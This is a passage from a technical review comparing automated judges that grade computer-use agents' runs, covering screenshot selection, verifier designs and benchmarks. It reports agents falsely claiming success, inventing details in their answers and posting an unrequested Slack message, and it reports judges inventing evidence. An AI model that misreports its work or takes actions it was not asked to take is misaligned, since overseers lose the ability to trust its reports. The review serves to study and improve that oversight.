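| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 42.9% | 5.4% |

On ScienceBoard, the screenshot judge accepted 24 of the 40 successful runs and 32 of the 129 failed ones, so most of the runs it accepted were failures. Its false-positive rate was still lower than on OSWorld, where the agent succeeded more often.

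*VeriCUA*'s own method also accepted 24 of the successful ScienceBoard runs, but only 7 of the failed ones. It is stricter, and it reached no verdict on 30% of the runs, which count as rejections here. But strictness alone would usually reject some successful runs too, so looking inside the machine probably helped.

Switching the screenshot judge from Gemini 3 Flash to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its share of correct verdicts on the Android tasks only from 78.4% to 79.7%. This small gain again suggests that the judge lacked information, although *VeriCUA* doesn't separate misreads from failures that the last screenshot couldn't show.

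The screenshot judge's actual false-positive rate on OSWorld may be somewhat lower than 27.9%, because the labels came from the benchmark's scripts, which are sometimes wrong. *VeriCUA*'s method accepted 28 runs that the scripts counted as failures, and the scripts were wrong about roughly 18 of them. If the screenshot judge accepted the same 18, correcting the labels would lower its false-positive rate to about 21%.

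## The Universal Verifier: checking each requirement against its own screenshots

A judge that receives only the last screenshot can't see an error message that appeared earlier and went away. Suppose the coffee shop shows "Card declined" in one of 50 screenshots, and the agent closes the message and carries on. A judge given five random screenshots would receive the one with the message 10% of the time, and a judge given the last five would receive it only if the message appeared near the end.

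*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, which Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, describes the Universal Verifier, a judge that looks through every screenshot for evidence about each part of the task. It accepts far fewer failed runs than two earlier judges, but it also rejects many successful ones.

### Messages that come and go

Judges can miss error messages. When an agent failed to fork a code project, all of Pan and colleagues' judges overlooked the error on the page. But it's unclear how often this happens, or how often a missing screenshot is the cause. *CUARewardBench* has no separate category for dialogs, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* categorizes the agents' mistakes but doesn't count the messages that judges missed.

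Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *CUA-Recovery*, a study of how desktop agents recover from mistakes. They examined 619 failed runs and noted when each error first became evident. The error became evident at the final step in 361 runs and earlier in 241. In the other 17, it was never evident from the record.

So a judge that looks only at the end might miss the evidence in up to 39% of these failures. The real share is probably lower, because many early errors leave traces that stay on the screen. But some errors became evident at the final step only because the agent falsely reported success, and the last screenshot might not contradict that report.

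The judge also needs to see what happened after the message. If the agent enters another card and the order goes through, a judge given only the "Card declined" screenshot could reject a good run. No method of choosing screenshots will find a message that appears and disappears between two of them.

### Two earlier ways of choosing screenshots

WebVoyager's judge, from 2024, keeps at most the last 30 screenshots by default, so it would drop the first 20 of a 50-screenshot run. It also reads the agent's final answer.

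This judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks in its original test. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found much lower agreement on a newer set of 300 tasks on live websites. They blame this mainly on the agents' final answers, which often contained invented details that the judge believed. They also suspect that long runs put too many images into one prompt.

Their alternative, WebJudge, works in three steps:

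1. A model lists the key points of the task, such as the location and rating of a restaurant.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Screenshots below a threshold are dropped.
3. It gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions. It never sees the agent's final answer.

The table compares the judges' agreement with people when all the judges used GPT-4o. The middle column averages the results across the five agents on which Xue and colleagues tested every judge. One of the five, OpenAI's Operator, often took more than 100 screenshots per run.

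| Judge | Screenshots used | Agreement, five agents | Agreement, Operator only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Last one | 78.4% | 71.7% |
| WebVoyager's judge | All, up to a limit | 73.9% | 76.7% |
| WebJudge | Those scored as relevant | 82.9% | 81.8% |

Using all the screenshots was worse on average than using one, but better on Operator's long runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screenshot choice, because WebVoyager's judge was also the most exposed to the agents' claims.

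Choosing relevant screenshots doesn't seem to require a large model. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for this step and used a larger model for the others. On three agents not in the smaller model's training data, this version's verdicts matched human judgments 84% to 87% of the time, slightly more often than those of WebJudge running entirely on o4-mini.

WebJudge still gives each screenshot a single score for the whole task. In the coffee run, several checkout pages might score high while the product page, the only one that shows the weight, falls below the threshold.

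### What the Universal Verifier does

The Universal Verifier gives each screenshot a separate score for each requirement. In the version of the coffee run where the agent buys 1 kg but reports 250 g, the main steps would be:

1. **Write the requirements.** A model that sees only the instruction lists what has to be true: ground decaf, one 250 g bag, the home address, an order placed. Each requirement is worth some points.
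2. **Score the text.** A model scores the requirements from the record of the agent's actions, without any images. The agent's report of a 250 g bag may earn full points here.
3. **Rate the screenshots.** A model rates every screenshot against every requirement. The product page should score high for the weight, and the confirmation page for the order.
4. **Examine the best few.** For each requirement, a model looks closely at the most relevant screenshots and writes down what they show. It should now find "1 kg".
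5. **Score again.** A model scores the requirements a second time using this evidence. Further checks look for things the user didn't ask for and decide whether the user would consider the task done.

The verifier writes the requirements before scoring them because early versions did both in one step, and the model tended to choose requirements that matched what the agent had done. Writing them separately can still produce requirements that the task didn't ask for. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an early version also required ticket information and web links, and so failed a good run.

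In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent had to find a magazine's pick for the best men's face wash and buy it on Amazon. A screenshot from the research stage scored 10 out of 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two requirements. The last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for progress towards the purchase. A judge that looked only at the end of the run would have had no evidence that this was the right face wash.

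This takes a lot of computation. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three requirements needs more than 60 model calls, most of them to rate the screenshots.

The verifier can still miss a relevant screenshot, although it is designed not to. Suppose the model that rates the screenshots misses the "Card declined" box and gives that checkout page a 4. If a later page scores 8, the verifier can discard the checkout page, and no later step will check it again. When scores are tied, the verifier also favors later screenshots. This makes sense when the latest page shows the current state, but it could discard an earlier screenshot that shows a brief message.

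### Why score without images first

The Universal Verifier first scores without the screenshots because its designers think images can make unsupported claims harder to catch. A judge that sees a plausible page may infer something from it that the agent never established.

For example, an agent might report that the coffee will arrive on Tuesday without checking the delivery date. A judge given a screenshot of a checkout page with a delivery section could easily attribute the date to that page, while a judge given only the list of actions may detect that the agent never looked it up. If the two scores differ, the verifier examines the case more closely.

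This seems plausible, but the paper doesn't report how much the first scoring adds on its own. The first scoring also can't help when both scores contain the same mistake. If the agent reports 250 g and the judge misreads "1 kg" as "250 g", the scores will match.

One of the errors that the verifier caught was a single wrong number. The task was to look up an image-captioning model and report notable performance comparisons. The agent opened the abstract of the model's paper, which gave an improvement of "+2.8%" on a standard captioning score, but reported "+6.2%". The rest of the run looked fine. To catch the error, a judge had to find the screenshot of the abstract, read the number correctly and compare it with the agent's answer.

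### Agreement with people

The Microsoft team tested the three judges on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The team's annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside reviewers labelled another 106. A judge's false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects.

| Judge | Model | False-positive rate, 140 runs | False-negative rate, 140 runs | False-positive rate, 106 runs | False-negative rate, 106 runs |
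| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The 0.01 is probably too optimistic, because the designers tuned the verifier on those same 140 runs. Over three weeks, the lead designer tried 32 versions and judged them by their agreement with these labels, so the 106 runs are a better test.

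In that test, the fairest comparison for the Universal Verifier is WebJudge on GPT-5.2, since both judges use the same model and reject about 30% of the successful runs. By the published rates, each accepted about 12 of the 17 successful runs. WebJudge also accepted about 23 of the 89 failed runs, while the Universal Verifier accepted about 7.

The verifier's precision is still only about 62%, because so few of the runs succeeded. If the accepted runs were used as training data, more than a third of them would be failures.

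The Universal Verifier's near-zero false-positive rate depends on the newer model as well as the design. When the verifier ran on GPT-4o, its false-positive rate was 0.36. On the 140 runs, switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lowered that judge's false-positive rate from 0.45 to 0.10. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* is therefore only partly right to conclude that the improvement comes from the design and not from the newer model.

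The design seems to offer a better trade-off between accepting failed runs and rejecting good ones. With GPT-5.2, the older judges became so strict that they rejected 44% and 57% of the good runs, compared with 32% for the Universal Verifier. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier had lower rates of both kinds of error than WebVoyager's judge.

The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. On the WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6% and an agent built on GPT-5 a rate of 90.6%. The Universal Verifier gave them 37.9% and 71.0%. Both judges rank the GPT-5 agent higher, but its lead is 16 points under the benchmark's judge and 33 under the Universal Verifier. The verifier rejects many good runs, so its figures may well be too low.

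### What the human reviewers overlooked

Another problem is that the verifier's verdicts may have influenced the labels for the 106 runs. Two reviewers first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasons and could change their judgments. The table above uses the labels from after they saw the verdict.

The reviewers changed 34 of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded. They changed 31 from success to failure and two to success, all in line with the verifier. The other change went against the verifier.

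One reviewer described several of these changes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent set the filters correctly, and the reviewer trusted the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In another, the agent listed the services at some UPS pickup points. The services sounded normal, so the reviewer accepted the answer, then realised that no screenshot showed them.

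The first human error is a misread, and the second is close to invented screen content. Microsoft's expert also disputed some of AgentRewardBench's human labels, so such errors aren't limited to one group of reviewers.

But the reviewers may sometimes have deferred to a confident explanation. The study had no group that looked again without seeing the verdict, so we can't tell how many of the 31 changes came from the second look and how many from persuasion.

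This matters for the results. The published rates imply that the number of runs labelled successful fell from about 29 to about 17. The table shows how one set of the verifier's verdicts compares with both sets of labels:

| Labels | Successes the verifier rejected | Failures the verifier accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing the verdict | 18 of 29 (62%) | 4 of 77 (5%) |
| After seeing the verdict | 6 of 17 (35%) | 4 of 89 (4%) |

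The low false-positive rate holds up either way, but the false-negative rate doesn't. The reviewers' first verdicts also don't support the claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, those verdicts agreed with each other at 0.57 but with the verifier at only 0.39.

### When the text and the image disagree

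When a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the Universal Verifier relies on the screenshot. It also counts a claim with no evidence as a failure. But the agent doesn't have to state every fact that the screenshots show. For example, if it finds female cardiologists without saying that they are women, photographs on the page can confirm it.

This rule depends on the judge reading screenshots correctly, because a judge that misreads one will overrule an agent that was right.

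*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with a stricter rule for individual steps. One model picks out the important steps, and another compares the screenshots before and after each one. The second model must not report success if crucial evidence is missing or out of view, and it can't treat the agent's own text as proof. A reviewing model then looks for gaps, and a final judge decides.

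In one example, an agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note. The first round of checks would have led the judge to wrongly accept the run. The reviewing model then flagged possible problems with the capital letters, the cursor position and saving the file, and the final judge rejected the run.

The final judge is more lenient than the step checks. It can accept a clear record without contradictions even if some minor steps remain unconfirmed. This turns out to be essential. Li and colleagues tried different versions on 1,409 runs:

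| Version | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Assume that every chosen step worked | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| Accept only if every chosen step passes | 89.7% | 5.0% |

Checking the screenshots removed many false successes. But requiring every step to pass rejected almost everything, probably because agents often make a mistake and then correct it.

*CUA-Recovery* instructs its judge to treat the record of actions and tool output as the main evidence and to use screenshots only as support. The judge shouldn't reject a run just because no screenshot clearly shows a completed operation. A claim that appears only in the agent's final message still doesn't count.

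This rule exists because many desktop agents now do much of their work by typing commands, which may leave little to see. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's score on one benchmark rose from 45.1% to 85.0% when the judge read all the evidence. However, the two figures use different measures, and the second counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so the judge can't account for the whole increase.

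This judge agreed with the human verdicts on 75 of 80 tasks. All five errors were rejections of tasks that people had accepted. This is encouraging, but the judge accepted only 15 tasks in total, and the check didn't include GPT-5.5's runs.

Under all three rules, the judge does not accept the agent's claims without evidence. The rules differ mainly on whether an action counts when its result isn't visible, and the best choice probably depends on how the agent works. In the run where an agent filled in customer numbers with a command but the open spreadsheet didn't refresh, a judge that puts screenshots first would tend to reject correct work. In the coffee run, a judge that puts actions first might treat the click on "Place order" as a completed purchase and give too little weight to the red error line. None of the three papers compares these rules on the same runs.

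### Letting the judge choose what to look at

A judge could read the list of actions and choose which screenshots to open, instead of following a fixed procedure. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on recordings of people doing computer tasks, typically 121 steps long.

The recordings come in pairs with slightly different instructions, so swapping them produces a failure that looks competent. In one 115-step recording, someone makes a neat logo with a pentagon instead of the triangle specified in the instruction.

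Each model judged the runs in two ways. It either received the whole run at once or used tools to open the screenshots it chose. In the table, the accuracy figures are for the 528 hardest items, while the screenshot counts are averages over all 1,373:

| Judge model | Whole run: successes accepted / failures rejected | Own choice: successes accepted / failures rejected | Average number of screenshots opened |
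| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% / 80.7% | 71.8% / 90.0% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% / 84.7% | 65.6% / 89.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% / 47.2% | 67.4% / 71.1% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% / 61.5% | 75.3% / 65.4% | 6.0 |

All four rejected more failures when they chose for themselves, but only GPT-5.5 also accepted more successes. Qwen rejected so many more successful runs that its average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Two Gemma 4 models opened only about one screenshot per run and became worse at rejecting failures.

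GPT-5.5 opened about a tenth of the screenshots in a typical run. If it had picked them at random, it would have had a 10% chance of finding an error message that appeared in only one screenshot, as in the coffee example. It must have chosen much better than random on these tasks, presumably because it used the list of actions to decide where to look. An unexpected error message might be harder to find from that list, since the actions around it can look ordinary. *AgentHorizon* doesn't test this, because its failures come from swapped instructions.

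It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.5's improvement came from choosing screenshots. The judges that received the whole run got images of only 512 × 332 pixels, so sharper images may explain part of the improvement. The surrounding software matters too. Qwen's average accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 71.6% across three different sets of tools, all below its score without tools.

The hardest items may be unfair to Qwen, because the researchers selected them based on the errors of three open models using tools, one of which was also a Qwen model. On the easier items, using tools lowered Qwen's score by only 2.4 points and raised GPT-5.5's by 8.2.

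A judge that looks for proof that the agent did what the user asked can still miss unrequested actions. In one case, the agent finished the requested project work, but the recording also showed an unrequested post to a company-wide Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. The Universal Verifier separately checks for such side effects because a list of requirements written in advance can't anticipate them all.

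## OSReward: verdicts that follow the agent's text more than the screen

Most judges receive the agent's own account of a run along with the screenshots. When the two disagree, as in the coffee run, the verdict depends on which one the judge relies on. *OSReward* (Sun et al., July 2026) changed one kind of evidence at a time. Changing the screenshots hardly affected the judges' accuracy, but removing the agent's text clearly lowered it.

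### 27 judges and 1,019 runs

Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models produced the runs on websites, an Android phone, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run after going through every screenshot, thought and action. They disagreed on a quarter of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled those. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures. Even a correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed it instead of finding or checking it during the run.

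The 27 judges had less information. Each received the agent's reasoning and actions for every step, but only the last five screenshots, with a red circle where the agent had clicked. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Correct, hard subset | Failures accepted, hard subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
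| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 27.0% | 7.8% | 63.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 3.2% | 31.0% | 39.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 0.2% | 53.7% | 31.1% | 98.5% |

The hard subset has 284 runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. Sun and colleagues deliberately included more failures (198) than successes (86). Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on both sets, but it scored 69.7% on the hard subset, the same as a judge that rejected every run. It accepted 60 of the successes and 60 of the failures, so its precision was 50%.

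Those 60 are nearly all of the roughly 64 failed runs it accepted in the whole benchmark. On the 735 runs outside the hard subset, it was right about 97% of the time. The 89.7% is therefore an average over many easy runs and a smaller number of very hard ones, and a judge's accuracy in practice will depend heavily on the mix.

### The failures that judges accept

On average, the 27 judges accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. Sun and colleagues used a vision-language model to sort the wrong verdicts, checked the results by hand, and found about three false successes for every false rejection. For the strongest judges, the ratio was closer to two to one. In two-thirds of all errors, the agent stopped short of the goal and the judge accepted the run.

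OSReward calls this the leading error of every judge, but that can't be right for GPT-5.2. By the published rates, GPT-5.2 rejected about 119 good runs and accepted only about 45 bad ones. Leniency is common among these judges but not universal.

Judges had markedly more trouble catching failures that depended on what was on the screen than failures of planning. In the screen failures, the agent misread text, missed a pop-up, or had the right plan but clicked the wrong spot. Sun and colleagues suggest that planning mistakes are easier to catch because the judge can find them in the agent's text. For example, if an agent is told to use the home address and its text never mentions an address, the omission is a sign of a mistake.

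An agent that misreads the screen leaves no such clue. If it mistakes the 1 kg bag for the 250 g one, everything it writes will be consistent with that error. When the run is long, the product page won't be among the last five screenshots, so the judge may never receive the screenshot that shows the error.

### Changing the screenshots, then the text

Sun and colleagues reran the judges with one part of the input changed:

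| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Nothing, but some randomness in the judge's output | Stable | 6–9% |

Removing the red circles didn't lower accuracy either. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend.

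Repeating the same question to the same judge changes 6–9% of its verdicts when its output has some randomness (last row). Altering the screenshots changed 5–7%, which is no more than this ordinary instability. Removing all the text had an effect about three times as large.

Even the small changes matter if the verdicts serve as training rewards. Accuracy can stay the same while 6 runs in 100 get a different reward, because about three wrong verdicts become right and three right ones become wrong. These changes cancel out in an evaluation's average, but an agent in training receives each verdict as a separate reward.

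In the third row, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Because there are only two possible verdicts, every change either spoils a correct one or corrects a wrong one. About 15% of all verdicts therefore went from right to wrong and almost 8% went from wrong to right, or roughly 152 and 79 verdicts in a benchmark of this size. The text helped more often than it hurt, though it hurt fairly often.

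The same calculation for the agent's reasoning alone gives 6.7% spoiled and 4.9% corrected. Some of these changes must come from the instability that any small change in the input produces. Still, leaving out the agent's reasoning seems to harm a judge's verdicts little, as long as the judge still receives the list of actions.

### Why this doesn't make images useless

Sun and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends mainly on the text and that the visual details barely matter. The tests support a narrower claim, because every judge received at least one screenshot. The results show that a second, fifth or sixteenth screenshot adds little on average for a judge that already has one screenshot and all the text, but they don't show what the first one adds.

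The text test also removed the judge's record of earlier steps, along with the agent's opinions. In a 50-step run, a judge given only the last five screenshots has no record of the first 45 steps. The loss from removing text was several times larger on the web, where the agent's typed words often carry information that the last few screenshots don't show. A fairer comparison of text with images would give the judge every screenshot and no text.

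Judges can do reasonably well from images alone. In *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V had the screenshots and no agent text, and its verdicts were right for about 80% of a nearly balanced set. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, gave five older models only the instruction and the final screenshot:

| Judge | macOS tasks | Windows tasks | Linux tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
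| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

The ranking is more informative than the percentages, which depend on how often the agents failed. The two commercial models did better than the three small open ones on every system, which suggests that they got some information from the screenshot.

An average can also hide the runs for which a screenshot is decisive. Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on OSWorld runs and found that once a run passed 16 steps, accuracy dropped from 76% to 57% and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. They think this happens because the final five screenshots can't confirm that a long task was completed. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that the choice of screenshots hardly matters, unless the longest runs are too few to move the average.

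Longer runs aren't always harder to judge, though. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave judges every screenshot, and the judges' accuracy on OSWorld was 71% for runs of up to ten steps and 89% for runs of more than thirty. The agent succeeded in only 2% of its longest runs, and most of the failures were easy to recognise because it had often opened irrelevant programs or deleted files.

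Model judges also neglect one kind of input in tasks other than computer use. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) altered the question, the image or the answer in more than 1,800 examples from such tasks, and the 26 models it tested as judges systematically neglected some of what they were given.

### From the agent's account to an invented confirmation

This dependence on text may explain how a judge comes to report a confirmation that no screenshot shows. In the coffee run, the judge has the agent's claim that the order is complete, a click on "Place order" and a screenshot of the checkout page. If it accepts the run, it has to explain why, and the natural explanation is that the order went through and the shop confirmed it. The judge then reports the agent's claim as something it saw. The AgentRewardBench judge that reported cereal as purchased may have made its error in a similar way, although there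 the agent hadn't clearly claimed a purchase.

A warning in the prompt doesn't prevent this. *OSReward* warned all 27 judges that the history might wrongly claim success and that the listed actions might not have worked. Sun and colleagues propose a stronger version of this warning, telling judges to verify completion explicitly, but they haven't tested it.

The clearest example of invented content comes from a judge that Andrade and colleagues tested on a page of classified adverts. The user wanted the location of an item whose picture included a Black Friday logo. The agent answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" at once, without opening the advert. The judge first noted that clicking the item would lead to a page with the location. It then accepted the answer as "the most specific location given on the product page", although no product page appears in the run.

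The benchmark's script also accepted this answer because the location happened to be correct. A judge can invent its evidence and still be scored as correct, so some invented content won't show up in accuracy figures. The run would have failed under the stricter rule in *OSReward*.

The judge's input here included the agent's answer but not its reasoning. Andrade and colleagues withheld the agents' reasoning throughout, and the judges still accepted far too many failures, so the agent's account can't be the whole cause of leniency. Sun and colleagues' explanation of the leniency is plausible, but they report only how removing the text changed accuracy. Reporting whether the judges accepted fewer failed runs without it would have tested the explanation more directly.

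### Misreads and unchecked claims

Several failed runs in *OSReward* show how much the cause of a false success can vary:

| Run | What the screenshots showed | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share statistics on Yahoo Finance | The correct figure and the period it covers | The agent misread both |
| A task requiring the command `git status` | No such command and no output from it | The agent's account suggested the step was done |
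| A formula in a spreadsheet | A result of zero beside source data that wasn't zero | The agent saved the file without noticing |
| A recently popular documentary | A date of 2017 | The agent presented it as recent |

In the Yahoo Finance run, the agent had to report Nvidia's "beta", which measures how strongly a share price moves with the market. It reached the right page but misread the value. A judge that accepts the run may have misread the same small number, or it may have copied the number from the agent's text without looking at the screen. The verdict is the same either way, but a larger image could help only in the first case.

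In the `git status` run, the user asked for a command that lists which files in a software project have changed. The command never appears in the terminal, so there is nothing for a judge to misread. Sun and colleagues say the agent's narration overrides the evidence. A judge that accepts the run has not checked the agent's claim. If it also writes that the output was visible, it has invented screen content.

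The spreadsheet is harder to classify because the type of error depends on whether the judge detected the zero on the screen. If it missed the zero, it misread the screen. If it detected the zero and still accepted the run, it reasoned badly, because the nonzero data should have raised doubts about the total. The plausible formula and the saved file both made further checking seem unnecessary.

The documentary case is mainly an example of an unchecked claim. The film's date was visible, and the agent had no evidence that the film was recently popular. Several judges still accepted the run.

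A judge has to verify the agent's claims, which the Universal Verifier tries to do by scoring each run with and without images. Another option is to withhold the agent's text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge that sees selected video frames of the run but not the agent's reasoning or actions.

### More reasoning and more judges

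Longer reasoning helps weak judges most. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4. GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at its medium reasoning setting to 90.4% at its highest, slightly above the best result in the main comparison.

Voting among different judges adds little because they tend to make the same mistakes. The best judges' verdicts agreed with each other at about 0.71, corrected for chance. Choosing models from different companies hardly changed this. Across all the judges, average agreement was 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 between families. A majority vote of three top judges beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost.

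Sun and colleagues also found that for 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right. They take this as a sign that better ways of combining verdicts could help. But the figure is less promising than it sounds, because the difficulty is knowing which judge to believe about a given run. A judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would reach 100% between them, and the pool includes some very lenient judges and a few strict ones.

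The agent's text may be one reason for the shared errors. Xu and Wang's results suggest that a model repeats its own misreads, and different models might be expected to misread different things. But if three judges all take "the order is complete" from the same sentence, they will share the error even if one of them reads screenshots more accurately. Nobody has checked whether judges agree less without the agent's text, which would be fairly easy to test with these data.

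Asking one model repeatedly does no better. Andrade and colleagues took the most common of eight answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. This raised the share of failed runs the model rejected from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and lowered it from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a single answer was right only 48% of the time on average, and voting can't correct a model that is wrong more often than right.

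Adding a third answer option had a larger effect. When the same model could answer only "success" or "failure", it rejected 36% of the failed *VisualWebArena* runs. When it could also answer "partial success", which counted as a failure, it rejected 47% and still accepted 90% of the successful runs. The model was apparently more likely to report that something was missing when it didn't have to call the whole run a failure.

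### Judges trained on agreed verdicts

The strong judges are expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that one modest round of reinforcement learning needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They therefore trained their own judges, OS-Shepherd. The smaller one has 9 billion parameters and would cost about $68 for the same number of verdicts.

For training data, OSReward collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judges on a separate set of runs. It kept only the runs on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the verdict and the reasoning. A short second stage of reinforcement learning used about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that the model judged correctly only some of the time.

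The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts, all runs | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Correct verdicts, hard subset | 39.4% | 60.2% |
| Hard failures accepted (of 198) | 170 | 84 |
| Hard successes accepted (of 86) | 84 | 57 |
| Precision, hard subset | 33% | 40% |

Training halved the number of hard failures that the model accepted, but it also made the model reject about a third of the hard successes. Much of the gain on the hard subset came from greater strictness, which raises accuracy when 70% of the runs are failures. The average of the model's accuracy on successes and on failures rose by only 6 points on that subset. The improvement was more convincing on the full benchmark, where precision rose from about 65% to 82%.

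Keeping only near-unanimous verdicts as training labels removes cases where the judges disagree, but it keeps any error they all share. If every strong judge accepts the same false closing message, the failed run enters the training data labeled as a success, with a confident explanation attached. Varying the judges and the screenshots reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Sun and colleagues also did not train an agent with OS-Shepherd's verdicts, so its value as a reward has so far only been inferred from its accuracy.

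### Writing down what success looks like first

Andrade and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. They call it self-grounded verification, and it splits the judgment in two:

1. The model receives the instruction and the first screenshot, but nothing that the agent did. It describes how someone would normally complete such a task.
2. The model receives its own description together with the full run, and gives a verdict.

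In one example, the user wanted the cheapest deodorant in a category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped. An ordinary judge accepted this and wrote that the agent had added the cheapest one. With self-grounded verification, the model first wrote that a shopper would sort the results by price, look for the word on the packaging and check out. It then wrote that the agent had neither compared prices nor checked the packaging, and called the run a partial success. It didn't mention the missing checkout, which its own description had included.

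The two steps have to be separate. When the model wrote the description of success and the verdict in one answer, having already seen the run, accuracy rose only from 65% to 66%. With separate steps it reached 76%. Andrade and colleagues think a model that can see the run tends to describe success in a way that fits what the agent did. The Universal Verifier's designers had the same problem and also moved the requirements into an earlier step.

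The method raised accuracy for all 14 models in the main comparison, by 4 to 14 points. The largest gain in failures rejected was 25 points, for GPT-4.1 Mini. The table shows an older model and a stronger one:

| Judge and tasks | Failures rejected, ordinary judge | Failures rejected, two steps | Successes accepted, ordinary judge | Successes accepted, two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, *VisualWebArena* | 47% | 71% | 90% | 84% |
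| Gemini 2.5 Flash, OSWorld | 63% | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-5, *VisualWebArena* | 71% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-5, OSWorld | 86% | 92% | 90% | 90% |

The drawback is that some judges reject more good runs. Some of these rejections may be justified, because the labels come from the benchmarks' scripts. In one case, an agent bought the first canvas print in its search results without comparing prices, and the print happened to be the cheapest. The script accepted the run. The two-step judge rejected it because the agent had never established the price, and a person might well agree with the judge.

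The stricter verdicts also helped agents during a task. Andrade and colleagues had a judge check each *VisualWebArena* run when the agent tried to stop, and send the agent back with comments if the work looked incomplete. The agent's success rate was 45% without a judge, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. The two-step judge wrongly sent the agent back in 7.4% of tasks, but in most of these the agent checked its work again and still succeeded. Only 0.8% of tasks turned from successes into failures.

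Even with two steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 29% of the failed *VisualWebArena* runs. Andrade and colleagues trace many of the remaining errors to perception. In one run, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in a picture. In another, the judge noticed that the agent hadn't submitted a comment, but missed that it had miscounted some red keys and written the comment in the wrong place. To catch the misplaced comment, the judge would have had to see which of several small buttons the agent had clicked.

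## MobileJudgeBench: screenshot count, resolution and accessibility trees

People setting up a judge usually have to choose between many small screenshots and a few large ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this choice in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), which introduced MobileJudgeBench, a benchmark of phone runs. Shrinking the screenshots did little harm until the text became tiny, and adding accessibility trees made almost no difference.

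### Six methods and five models

MobileJudgeBench contains 931 runs by four agents on emulated Android phones, covering 289 tasks in 68 apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

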